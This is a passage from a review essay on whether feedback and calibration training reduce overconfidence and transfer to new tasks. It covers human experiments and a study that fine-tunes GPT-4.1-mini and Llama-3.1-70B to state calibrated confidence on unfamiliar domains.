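Rose and Windschitl then looked for conditions under which feedback would reduce this difference. In the first study, 56 students played three rounds with new categories each time. Among those who learned both players' scores, the difference barely changed, from 35.7 points to 33.7. In the second study, 44 participants judged the same four categories in all three rounds but took quizzes on only two of the categories. The difference fell from 25.7 to 20.8 points in the quizzed categories and from 26.3 to 21.0 in the others. They concluded that participants had learned only about the quizzed categories, because only that change was statistically significant, but the two reductions are almost the same size.

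Bias fell much more when participants had six rounds against the same opponent with the same two categories. In the fourth study, with 54 participants, the difference fell from 25.5 points to 9.2. Rose and Windschitl then asked for estimates in ten new categories against the same opponent, and the difference was 36.8 points. They had no comparison group without the six rounds of practice, but the difference was at least as large as the 32 points in the first round of the first study, so there is no sign that the reduction in bias carried over.

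Rose and Windschitl favour a version of the information account, in which participants began with vague ideas of what the opponent knew and so based their estimates mostly on their own knowledge. On this account, feedback made them surer about the opponent, but only in the categories they had played. A regression in the fourth study supports this. The weight of people's ratings of their own knowledge was about the same in the last round as in the first (0.76 and 0.74), while the weight of their ratings of the opponent's knowledge grew from −0.08 to −0.43. (The weight should be negative, since a more knowledgeable opponent is harder to beat.) The ratings themselves barely changed. People hadn't learned a general lesson such as "remember that the opponent finds it easy too", which would have helped them in any category.

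People also showed some signs of self-protection. Learning that one has a fair chance in a hard category is good news, while learning that one has only a fair chance in an easy category is bad news. In the third study, which had 25 participants, the average estimate for the hard category rose from 39.5% to 52.8% over six rounds of accurate feedback. The estimate for the easy category should have fallen from 58.4%, but it rose to 62.3%. The average over the two categories therefore went from 49%, which is nearly right, to almost 58%.

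Rose and Windschitl suggest that estimates for hard categories may have improved more because they started further from 50%. They did start further away across the studies taken together, but in the third study the starting distances were similar, at 10.5 and 8.4 points. The larger fourth study gives less support to self-protection as an explanation. Estimates for its easy category did fall, from 59% to 55%, and the average over both categories ended at 50.5%. The correction was still larger for the hard category, but the rates of correction didn't differ significantly.

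### A semester of exams

Students get several kinds of feedback at once. In *How to undo biased self-assessments*, Krajč, Ortmann and Ryvkin (2009) distinguish general information, such as gossip and the impression classmates make in study groups, from specific information, such as a student's own mark and rank. They expected both to help, and specific information to help more.

The participants were about 50 students in a preparatory semester in Prague who were competing for places in an economics doctoral programme. They came from many countries and knew little about each other at first. They predicted their microeconomics midterm results in week 1 and again in week 5, just before the exam, and predicted their final exam results in week 9. Between the first two predictions, only homework grades and general information could have helped them. By week 9, they also had their midterm marks.

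The students also predicted the class average, and *Are the Unskilled Really That Unaware?* (Krajč, 2008) reports how much they overestimated it. The table gives all figures on a 100-point scale.

| Average overestimation | Midterm, week 1 | Midterm, week 5 | Final, week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 33.4 | 29.2 | 14.3 |
| Class average | 23.9 | 22.5 | 4.4 |
| Difference | 9.5 | 6.7 | 9.9 |

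Students' overestimation of their own scores fell by 19 points over the semester, and their overestimation of the class average fell by just as much. Their average overplacement relative to the class, shown in the last row, was therefore no smaller at the end than at the beginning. They had probably learned that exams in this course were hard, rather than gained self-knowledge. The final was also a different exam, so it may have been closer to what they had expected all along.

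The students' estimates of their rank were somewhat more encouraging. On average, they placed themselves 23 percentage points too high in week 1 and 11 points too high in week 9, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. Weaker students improved the most. But even in week 9, nobody expected to finish in the bottom fifth of the class. Krajč and colleagues suggest that some students may have been unwilling to accept that they were at the bottom, while others may have known but feared the instructor would find out. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

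The researchers also ran a laboratory experiment with the same students, in which they controlled the feedback. In week 1, the students added two-digit numbers for three minutes and then answered questions about which of two European Union countries had more people. In week 9, they did similar tasks, but the country questions covered the world's 50 most populous countries. Before each task, the researchers told a randomly chosen half of the students their earlier score and rank on it, along with the group's average score. All the students estimated their results after each task.

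| Average overestimation of own rank, in percentage points | Week 1 | Week 9, no feedback | Week 9, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 11 | 16 | 2 |
| Comparing populations | 15 | 20 | 0 |

Students who learned their earlier rank stopped overestimating their rank on average, while those who didn't were as overconfident as before, despite nine weeks of getting to know their classmates. This is near transfer of self-assessment, since the second set of questions was new. It is also evidence that people sometimes apply feedback about themselves to their next performance. But with about 22 students in each group, the effect of feedback is only 1.8 times its standard error for adding and 1.9 times for populations, so neither result is conclusive by itself.

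The zero for populations also hides large individual errors. Students who received feedback were still wrong about their rank by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 32 for those who didn't. On the adding task, feedback reduced the average error from 30 points to 11. A student's rank in adding is probably more stable than her rank in guessing populations, so her old rank was a better guide to her new one. In the model, less of the adding result was luck, and $w$ should have been higher.

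Students still overestimated their scores on the adding task after getting feedback. They overestimated by 0.6 sums in week 1, and in week 9 by 1.0 with feedback and 1.8 without. They had become faster by then, and Krajč and colleagues think they misjudged their improvement.

### Players who know how good they are

If overconfidence comes only from a lack of information, years of accurate feedback should eliminate it. Tournament bridge and chess players are good subjects for testing this because they play the same game each time and get exact results for every session.

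Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, followed competitive players at a local bridge club for two months as they predicted their results before each session. The players knew how good they were relative to the others, and their memory of past results was unbiased. Their predictions were still too high, especially those of weaker players, and feedback on their results after every session didn't remove the bias.

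A common explanation for poor performers' overconfidence is what Schlösser, Dunning and colleagues (2013), in *How unaware are the unskilled?*, call a double curse: people who lack the knowledge to answer well also can't tell that their answers are bad. This can't fully explain overconfidence in bridge players who know their own level. The bridge study is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people protect an inflated view of their ability, since these players' views weren't inflated. They seem to have known how well they usually did but expected to do better this time. An evaluator who asked them only about their skill would have thought them well calibrated.

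Chess players tend to overestimate even their own skill. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for almost 19 years on average. A player's Elo rating is public and changes with her results. On average, players claimed that their true ability was 89 points above their rating. By the usual Elo formula, a player 89 points stronger than her opponent should score about 0.63 points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, and the top players were accurate.

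A player who is improving quickly could be right that her rating lags behind her ability. Heck and colleagues checked players' ratings a year later and found that only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they claimed. A well-founded prior belief cannot explain the result either, because it should carry very little weight after 19 years of tournaments. The study fits the third row of the table of predictions, where some overestimation remains after any amount of feedback.

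It is less certain that this optimism is about the self. Simons mentions research on football fans, who are overconfident about their favourite team every week even though they see its results. The fans are predicting a result they want rather than assessing their own ability, and the bridge players may have been doing the same. If so, people might be just as optimistic about a friend's score as about their own, and the anonymous colleague in the two-quiz experiment would be easier to judge mainly because nobody cared how he did. The bridge and chess studies don't settle this, because they compare players' claims about themselves with their results, not with what they would have predicted for a friend or a rival.

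## Whether calibration training carries over to other tasks in people

Calibration training shows people how well their confidence matched their results, for example that they were right on only 70% of the answers they felt sure of. Psychologists have been testing for more than sixty years whether this training helps on tasks it didn't cover. It can change how confident people are on those tasks, but there is much less evidence that it helps them tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

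### The first training experiments

Adams and Adams (1961) trained people's calibration on a series of tasks and then tested them on a separate one. Calibration also improved on the untrained task, but less than on the trained ones, according to the summary in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019).

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, ran 11 sessions in which people answered 200 general-knowledge questions and gave a probability for each answer. After every session, participants saw a graph of their calibration and several scores, and an experimenter discussed these with them for five to ten minutes (described in Stone and Opel, 2000, *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*). Participants learned a great deal, almost all of it after the first round of feedback. A second experiment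 with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. The two experiments trained only 24 people in total, so these results are a rough guide at best.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) split a confidence rating into two steps. A person first judges how certain she feels, then turns that feeling into a number. People are more often right when they feel surer, so the feeling seems somewhat useful, and the error may lie mainly in the number they choose. Training could correct that quickly, which could explain why one round of feedback is enough.

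Suppose a woman says 95% whenever she feels fairly sure, and feedback shows that she is right 75% of the time in those cases. After this one lesson, she can say 75% instead on any task that asks for a percentage. The change will help on a new task if her "fairly sure" answers are also right about 75% of the time on that task, but it won't help her tell right answers from wrong ones.

Keren argued that feedback helps only when the items are related. If training mainly corrects the numbers people use to state their confidence, it will help on another task only if people are right equally often on both tasks when they feel equally certain. Sharing a subject doesn't guarantee this, and tasks with nothing else in common can still meet the condition.

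### Performance feedback and teaching about the subject

Stone and Opel's own experiment tested two kinds of training on new items from the same task. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and named two historical periods for each. The students, who knew little about art, gave the probability that the work came from the later period. After 100 slides, the researchers divided them into three groups:

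- 29 students saw a graph of their own calibration and got a few minutes of individual advice, mostly to avoid extreme numbers.
- 30 students heard a half-hour lecture on how to recognise the periods.
- 25 students did an unrelated task.

Everyone then judged 100 new slides, half of them hard and half easy. The table shows the averages before and after training, with overconfidence in percentage points.

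| | Performance feedback | Art-history lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Accuracy, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Accuracy, easy slides | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| Discrimination index, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
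| Discrimination index, easy slides | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not change discrimination. On the hard slides, the reduction was larger than in the untrained group (p = 0.05), but on the easy slides the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. The students who received feedback became less overconfident by avoiding extreme numbers. Untrained students answered 0% and 100% more than anything else, while students who had received feedback rarely gave those answers and mostly stayed between 30% and 70%. On the easy slides, this caution turned slight overconfidence into slight underconfidence.

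The lecture taught students a lot about art but made them more overconfident on the easy slides, where their accuracy rose by 7 points and their average confidence rose by 14. Stone and Opel point out that the lecture presented the features of each period as fairly firm rules, so the students had reason to think they would now get nearly everything right. The students also had no feedback showing how much they had improved.

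The lecture improved discrimination, but Stone and Opel measured this by how well the stated probabilities separated later works from earlier ones, not right answers from wrong ones. A student who recognised every painting would get a perfect score on their index, although she would have no mistakes to detect. The gain therefore shows that the students learned art history, but not that they became better at noticing when they were wrong, which is what AUC measures.

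Earlier studies mostly agree about performance feedback. Stone and Opel describe an experiment by Benson and Önkal in which people forecast football games. Feedback about calibration made the forecasters less overconfident but didn't improve their discrimination, and feedback about discrimination improved nothing. Sharp, Cutler and Penrod instead found that feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Stone and Opel suspect that this improvement was an artefact. Participants left more than a third of the questions unanswered, so each gave few judgments, and feedback may have led them to use a wider variety of numbers, which can raise a discrimination score by itself.

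### A new subject with the same kind of question

Babadimas and colleagues wanted to know whether companies could train all their staff on general knowledge instead of writing a course for each speciality. They asked 54 current and recent petroleum-engineering students in Adelaide to give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer to each question, such as how many countries the Nile crosses.

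After a 30-question general-knowledge test, 25 students received a document that showed how overconfident they had been and advised them to give wider ranges. The other 29 received nothing. Both groups then took two 20-question tests, one on general knowledge and one on petroleum engineering.

On general knowledge, the trained students' ranges captured 42% of the answers before training and 59% afterwards. If their errors follow a bell curve, their ranges became about 1.5 times as wide but needed to be 2.3 times as wide. On petroleum engineering, their ranges captured 50% of the answers, almost the same as the untrained students' ranges (p = 0.87).

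Two comparisons lead to different conclusions about whether any of the training carried over. The trained students did 8 points better on petroleum than on their first general-knowledge test, which suggests that about half the benefit transferred. But they did no better on petroleum than students without training, which suggests that none did. The second comparison is normally better, because the petroleum questions may simply have suited the trained students, which would distort the first. Here, though, 72% of the untrained group had already learned about calibration elsewhere, compared with 40% of the trained group, and this could have hidden some transfer. The only strong conclusion Babadimas and colleagues draw is that any transfer was well short of complete.

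They suggest that the students failed to recognise that the lesson applied to petroleum questions. Research on problem-solving has found similar failures, in which people who have learned a solution don't use it on a problem with the same structure but a different subject. The students may instead have thought of the lesson but believed that, as engineers, they didn't need wide ranges in their own field. A third group, reminded to use the same method, could have separated the two explanations. If the reminder had restored the benefit, the problem would have been a failure to recognise that the lesson applied.

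A training app had somewhat more success. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* tested it in a forecasting tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. In an analysis that matched similar students with each other, less than 30 minutes of generic training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. Only the more challenging version of the training had this effect. The result calls for caution, according to the paper, because the effect was small.

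### From general knowledge to eyewitness memory

Courts would like to know whether confident witnesses are reliable. In *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It* (Bornstein and Zickafoose, 1999), 96 students watched a film clip of about three minutes and answered 50 general-knowledge questions, rating their confidence in each answer. Two days later, just before the students answered 50 questions about the clip, the researchers told one group that they had been overconfident on general knowledge, a second group that most people had been, and a third group nothing about confidence.

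| Eyewitness questions | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Told "you were overconfident" | 54% | 2 points |
| Told "most people were overconfident" | 58% | 10 points |
| Told nothing | 69% | 17 points |

This is the largest transfer effect in any of the training studies, and it took one page of instructions. Both groups seem to have taken their message as advice to use lower numbers, so the effect probably has little to do with self-knowledge. The second group learned nothing about their own performance, yet their confidence was 11 points lower than in the group told nothing. The first group's confidence was another 4 points lower, but that difference could be chance. Everyone in the first group also got the same message, whatever their own results.

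The feedback did not improve discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Bornstein and Zickafoose also found no improvement in the calibration score, but that score was very noisy. Their scale had 16 levels of confidence for 50 questions, so each level had about three answers on average, and accuracy over three answers can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Cutting overconfidence from 17 points to 6 should have improved the score by about 0.025. The standard error of the comparison, calculated from the published spread of scores, was about 0.017, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of that size.

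Bornstein and Zickafoose also compared how people did on both tasks without training. In an earlier experiment with 117 students, those who were more confident about general knowledge were also more confident about an event they had witnessed (a correlation of 0.33), although those who knew more facts did not remember the event significantly better (0.09). The correlation for discrimination (skill at sorting right answers from wrong ones) was 0.16. In the film experiment, the correlations were 0.49 for confidence and 0.24 for discrimination. People evidently have a habitual level of confidence that they apply to quite different questions. Discrimination looks less general, but 50 questions can't measure it precisely, and imprecise measurement lowers a correlation.

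### From judging brightness to recognising pictures

In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) tested whether calibration training carries over to very different tasks. Online participants saw two images, chose the one with brighter lines and rated their confidence from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high). They did this 270 times in each of eight sessions. After every 27 trials, 29 participants received points for how well their confidence had matched their accuracy, while 32 controls received points for the difficulty of the images they could tell apart.

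Before and after these sessions, everyone took a memory test that asked them to pick which of two images they had seen earlier. Both tests used shapes and words, but each participant trained on either shapes or words, not both. The program adjusted the difficulty of every task except memory for words to keep accuracy at about 75%, so changes in skill couldn't distort the confidence measures.

The group that received points for confidence improved its calibration score, and the controls didn't. The improvement was about as large for memory as for brightness. Carpenter and colleagues compared statistical models with and without a difference between the two tasks, and the data supported the model without a difference by about ten to one.

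Rouy and colleagues have since criticised the experiment for confounds, and the scoring rule gives one reason to doubt that participants learned to monitor themselves. The program treated the four ratings as probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and each trial earned

$$1 - (z - p)^2$$

where $z$ is the result (1 or 0) and $p$ is the probability assigned to the rating. This is one minus the Brier score, so it is a proper rule. But each question had two options, so even a blind guess is right half the time. A participant could therefore never gain by choosing 1 or 2 unless she thought she had probably picked the wrong image. Someone who is right 75% of the time and gives every answer the same rating would score as follows:

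| Rating given to every answer | Probability the program assigns | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low confidence | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2, low confidence | 1/3 | 0.64 |
| 3, high confidence | 2/3 | 0.81 |
| 4, very high confidence | 1 | 0.75 |

A participant who went from always rating her confidence 2 to always rating it 3 would raise her score by 0.17, even though her ratings still wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The same change would raise her score on any two-choice task of similar difficulty, including the memory test. The trained group learned how the scoring worked only after the first memory test, and the controls never received points for confidence.

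Several results suggest such a move. The trained group's confidence rose in the first session and then stayed level. Those who started with the worst calibration on brightness improved most on memory, as one would expect of people who had been choosing 1 and 2 too often. If both gains came from one general skill, the people who improved most on brightness should also have tended to improve most on memory. They didn't particularly, though 29 people are too few to be sure. Carpenter and colleagues confirmed with simulations that higher confidence alone would improve the calibration score.

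This does not explain their second finding as easily. Efficiency, which measures discrimination while allowing for task performance, also rose in the trained group (p = 0.015) but not in the controls. It rose gradually over the eight sessions, whereas in the simulations a rise in confidence alone lowered it. The gain was similar for the kind of image participants had not trained on. If the gain survives the critique, it is evidence of near transfer of discrimination.

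The data on efficiency are inconclusive for memory, with odds of 1.18 to 1 on whether the two tasks differed. Participants' efficiency on the memory test was already high before training, so it may have had little room to rise. Carpenter and colleagues call the improvement domain-general, but their only evidence for that is the calibration score.

### Confidence shifts that nothing on the task justifies

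These training studies used feedback that was meant to be accurate. Other researchers have changed people's confidence with feedback that had little or nothing to do with their performance.

In *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, Le Denmat, Verguts and Desender (2024) analyse an experiment in which people learned three perceptual tasks. The experimenters gave them made-up feedback that they were better than most others on one task, average on another and worse than most on the third. After the feedback stopped, participants were still more confident in individual answers on the tasks where they had received praise, although their accuracy was the same on all three.

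Le Denmat and colleagues model a person's confidence using an adjustable weight on the evidence for her choice and an adjustable constant that raises or lowers her confidence whatever the evidence. The invented feedback changed both, with criticism lowering the weight and praise raising the constant. Only the constant could carry over to a new task regardless of what the person sees there.

Katyal, Huys and colleagues (2025), in *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, tested whether such a shift in confidence carries over to a different task. In one game, people judged which of two kinds of berry a bush had more of. In another, they memorised a set of fruits and picked out the one they had seen. An "auditor" checked some of their answers and always reported truthfully, but in some blocks he checked mostly right answers and in others mostly wrong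 ones.

The auditor's timing had a very large effect on how well people thought they had done over the whole block. The difference between flattering and unflattering blocks was 1.77 standard deviations in each of two experiments, with 230 and 278 participants. Neither accuracy nor item difficulty changed. Difficulty is the more informative check, because the game adjusted it to keep everyone at about 71% correct.

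After flattering feedback on the berry task, people were also slightly more confident in their memory answers early in the next block, which had no feedback. Katyal and colleagues estimate this effect at 0.016 in the first experiment and 0.012 in the second. If their confidence scale ran from 0 to 1, that is between one and two percentage points. The 95% interval just touches zero in the first experiment, but the effect appeared again, more clearly, in the second, for which they had registered their hypotheses in advance. The effect is far too small to matter for a single decision, but it shows that a change in confidence can carry over from one task to another even when performance on neither task justifies it.

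True and complete feedback can mislead in the same way if the practice questions are unusual. In an experiment by Arkes and colleagues that Stone and Opel describe, people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Half then learned how they had done. On the next 30 questions, those without feedback were overconfident, while those with feedback leaned slightly towards underconfidence. Learning how badly they had done on the practice questions had lowered their confidence more than the later questions warranted.

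Whether a shift in confidence helps therefore depends on the target task. If people are overconfident by $g$ points on that task and training lowers their confidence by $s$ points, the new gap is $g - s$, which is closer to zero than the old one only if $s$ is less than $2g$. Bornstein and Zickafoose's feedback lowered confidence by 13 points. This helped on the eyewitness questions, where people were 17 points overconfident, and it would help wherever they are overconfident by more than 6.5 points. On questions like Stone and Opel's easy slides, where people were about 4 points overconfident, the same drop would leave them about 9 points underconfident.

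Stopping feedback can also change how people rate themselves. Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, had 29 people alternate between two tasks and then bet on the one they thought they had done better on. When the choice was between a hard task with feedback and an easy task without it, they more often bet on the hard one, although people were right 67% of the time on hard tasks and 85% on easy ones. Transfer tests usually come without feedback, so part of any fall in confidence on the target task may come from losing feedback rather than from training. A control group that also receives feedback and then loses it, like Carpenter and colleagues' controls, guards against mistaking one effect for the other.

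### Whether the level of confidence travels more readily than discrimination

The training studies that tested a different subject or kind of item line up as follows:

| Study | Trained on → tested on | Level of confidence or calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | Brightness of one kind of image → another kind | Improved | Improved |
| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff | General knowledge → other probability tasks | Modest gain on several, none on two | No gain even on the trained task |
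| Babadimas and colleagues | General knowledge → petroleum engineering | No clear gain | Not measured by this method |
| Bornstein and Zickafoose | General knowledge → eyewitness memory | Overconfidence fell from 17 points to 6 | No change |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Brightness → memory | Calibration score improved | Undecided |

The table is weaker evidence than it first appears that the level of confidence transfers better than discrimination. Discrimination can't transfer unless it first improves on the source task, and in most of these studies it either didn't improve or the feedback wasn't designed to improve it. Bornstein and Zickafoose told people only that their confidence was too high, not which answers to doubt. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave much fuller feedback, but discrimination still didn't improve on the questions used in training.

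The similarity of the tasks doesn't explain the pattern very well either. In Adelaide, the benefit disappeared when the subject changed, even though the question format stayed the same, while a large effect remained when the task changed from questions about facts to questions about a film clip. The timing of the advice may matter more, since Bornstein and Zickafoose put theirs on the first page of the target questionnaire, where its relevance was obvious.

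A fair comparison needs training that improves both the level of confidence and discrimination on the source task, and then measures how much of each gain remains on the target task. Only Carpenter and colleagues come close, and when they analyse level and discrimination separately, their data can't settle whether either gain carries over from brightness to memory. The human experiments therefore support only a narrower claim, that the level of confidence is much easier to change than discrimination, sometimes with a single sentence, and that the change can carry over to tasks where nobody has checked whether it is right.

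## Training a language model to state its confidence and testing it on new domains

Training a language model on thousands of its own answers can improve both its calibration and its discrimination, which allows a comparison that the human experiments couldn't make. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, then tested both on three subjects not covered in the training. Discrimination improved on all three, though in one case only slightly. Calibration improved on two and got worse on the third.

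### Turning agreement into stated confidence

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models have some internal information about whether they are right. The same year, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned a model to state its confidence by training it further on examples. The target for every question of a given type was the model's accuracy on that type. Such targets can teach a model which types of question are hard, but not which questions within a type it will get wrong.

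Steyvers and colleagues gave each question its own target confidence. They asked the model the question ten times, with some randomness in its output, and measured its agreement with itself as the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one. They then found how often the most common answer was right among all questions in the dataset with the same agreement. In their example from MMLU-PRO, a set of university-level multiple-choice questions, answers with an agreement of 8 out of 10 might be right only 35% of the time. The target for such a question is therefore 35%, plus or minus up to 5 points of random noise.

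Each training example consisted of a question, the model's most common answer and the target confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used 2,000 questions from MMLU-PRO, 2,000 from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 800 from TriviaQA. After training, the model states its confidence along with a single answer, so it doesn't have to be asked the same question ten times.

The training answer was the most common one even when it was wrong, so the examples taught the model no new facts. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on new questions from the same sources rose by only one point, which is within the margin of error, so a change in accuracy can't explain the improvement in AUC:

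| Trained and tested on | Accuracy before training | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO | 30% | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 21% | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 49% | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.08 |

### Why the starting error was so high

An ECE of 0.75 on school mathematics is surprisingly high, and the way the model had to answer had a lot to do with it. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence score, and the output format allowed only an integer as the answer, so the model apparently had no room to work through the problem first. By comparison, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved 94% of GSM8K when it could reason before answering, even without their additional training on mathematics problems.

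Steyvers and colleagues also made the training and test sets harder by dropping many of the easy questions. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same answer all ten times on a large share of questions, so they removed many of these to get a more even spread of agreement. On GSM8K, this cut the accuracy of the most common answer from 46% to 23%.

The untrained model's confidence hardly reflected any of this. If its miscalibration was nearly all overconfidence, its mean confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its ECE, which comes to 91% on MMLU-PRO, 96% on GSM8K, 90% on TriviaQA, and 91%, 92% and 91% on the three tests from new domains. GPT-4.1-mini was therefore close to the constant model described earlier, and its starting ECE mostly reflected how hard each test was. On the full GSM8K set, the same 96% confidence would have produced an ECE of about 0.50, and at 94% accuracy it would have looked almost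 perfectly calibrated.

The improvement in AUC is more impressive, because after training, the model's stated confidence in a single answer separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as agreement among the ten samples did. Steyvers and colleagues calculated that agreement had an AUC of 0.71 on MMLU-PRO, 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.79 on TriviaQA, using the same test sets.

### Medical, legal and truthfulness questions

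For the test on new domains, Steyvers and colleagues trained each model on all three sources together. The three new benchmarks were TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medical questions), and LegalBench (legal reasoning). The last figure in each cell of the table is for a model that also learned to compare questions, as discussed below.

| Untrained → trained to rate answers → trained on both tasks | AUC | ECE |
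|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, TruthfulQA | 0.67 → 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.10 → 0.18 → 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MetaMedQA | 0.71 → 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.23 → 0.18 → 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, LegalBench | 0.58 → 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.33 → 0.20 → 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, TruthfulQA | 0.66 → 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.08 → 0.18 → 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MetaMedQA | 0.54 → 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.27 → 0.09 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LegalBench | 0.60 → 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.34 → 0.08 → 0.03 |

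Learning to rate answers improved both measures in both models on the medical and legal questions. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1-mini got better at ranking its answers, but its ECE nearly doubled. Llama's ranking barely improved, and its ECE more than doubled.

Steyvers and colleagues pool the three tests and report that GPT-4.1-mini's ECE changed by −0.03, with p = 0.001. They weighted each test by its number of questions:

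$$\frac{790 \times 0.08 \;-\; 1373 \times 0.05 \;-\; 649 \times 0.13}{2812} \approx -0.03$$

The paper mentions that the improvement wasn't uniform, but the pooled figure alone suggests a small, reliable gain. The results improved greatly on one test and moderately on another but clearly worsened on the third, so an evaluator needs all three. The pooled change in AUC (+0.05) is much less misleading because the gains on the three tests were similar (0.06, 0.04 and 0.05).

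ECE has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the trained model was overconfident or underconfident on TruthfulQA, but underconfidence is much more likely. GPT-4.1-mini got 78% of these questions right after training, with an ECE of 0.18. If the error was all overconfidence, its mean confidence would have been 96%, up from about 91% before training, even though it had just learned to state lower numbers. If the error was all underconfidence, mean confidence fell to 60%. A drop of that size would have helped on the source questions, where the model was overconfident by 40 points or more, but on TruthfulQA it had been overconfident by only about 10 points before training.

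### Whether the mapping should hold elsewhere

Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini without converting agreement to accuracy, to measure the effect of the conversion. A question with an agreement of 8 out of 10 then had a target of about 80% instead of 35%. On new questions from the source datasets, ECE was between 0.23 and 0.40 without the conversion and between 0.04 and 0.08 with it, an average improvement of 0.27. AUC was the same either way, within the margin of error.

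Both results make sense because the conversion changes the target values but keeps them in nearly the same order. Questions with more agreement still tend to get higher targets, so the model's discrimination comes from agreement, while the conversion sets its level of confidence.

There is less reason to expect the level of stated confidence to remain accurate on a new task, because the right conversion from agreement to confidence differed even among the source datasets. Raw agreement differed from accuracy by an average of 29 points on the full MMLU-PRO set and 27 on GSM8K, but by only 8 on TriviaQA. A model trained on all three can learn a different conversion for each and choose between them based on the question. But its training gives it no basis for determining which conversion suits a legal question, or whether any of them does.

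The same level of agreement among a model's answers can mean different things, partly because the number of answer options varies. TruthfulQA questions had two options in this study. A model that guesses at random will give the more common answer 6.2 times out of 10 on average, and that answer will be right half the time. Most MMLU-PRO questions have ten options, so random guesses will usually produce only two or three matching answers out of 10. Agreement of 6 out of 10 is therefore weak evidence of knowledge on TruthfulQA and much stronger evidence on MMLU-PRO.

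Agreement also works only if a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may give the same wrong answer all ten times, and TruthfulQA consists of questions likely to elicit such answers. So a fixed conversion could produce confidence that is too high or too low on a new task. Steyvers and colleagues tested the version without the conversion only on the source datasets. Testing it on TruthfulQA would show whether the conversion caused the higher ECE there.

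They also checked the effect of the random noise in the targets. The model used only 12 different confidence values on TriviaQA when trained without noise, and 81 when trained with it. AUC and ECE were practically the same in both cases, so a wider range of confidence values isn't by itself a sign of better self-assessment.

### How much of each gain carries over

The supplement to the paper also has results for models trained on one source dataset and tested on another. There are six such combinations for each model. Averaging them gives a direct answer to whether the level of confidence carries over better than discrimination:

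| Average improvement | Tested on the same source | Tested on a different source | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, AUC | 0.16 | 0.05 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, ECE | 0.53 | 0.43 | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, AUC | 0.15 | 0.04 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ECE | 0.42 | 0.22 | 52% |

Both models kept more of their calibration gain than of their discrimination gain, as the human experiments suggested they would. One of the six Llama results is identical to another row in the published table and may be a copying error, but leaving it out changes little. GPT-4.1-mini's AUC still rose in five of the six combinations, which a habit of stating lower numbers couldn't have caused.

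GPT-4.1-mini started out overconfident by 41 to 75 points on all three sources, so stating lower confidence was bound to improve its calibration on any of them. The three new benchmarks were a harder test of calibration because the model had been less overconfident on them. There, it kept about 30% of its AUC gain, much as before, but only about 6% of its ECE gain.

Training on a single source can also make the model's answers less accurate. After training on trivia alone, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21% to 6%. Its AUC on those problems rose from 0.53 to 0.63, but the two AUCs aren't really comparable because accuracy fell so far and ended so low.

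### Rating one answer and choosing between two

Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to choose which of two questions they were more confident about. The questions in each training pair had different levels of agreement, and the target was the one with more. The researchers measured how often the model picked the question with more agreement and, for pairs where it answered only one question correctly, how often it picked that question. Chance is 0.5 on both measures.

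Learning to compare questions carried over to new domains. For GPT-4.1-mini, the agreement score rose by 0.07 on average and the correctness score by 0.05. This training didn't help the model rate single answers, where ECE stayed the same and AUC fell by 0.02. Learning to rate single answers didn't help it compare questions either. The agreement score fell by 0.02, and Steyvers and colleagues report no change in the correctness score. They conclude that the model learns the two tasks separately instead of using one shared estimate of its confidence.

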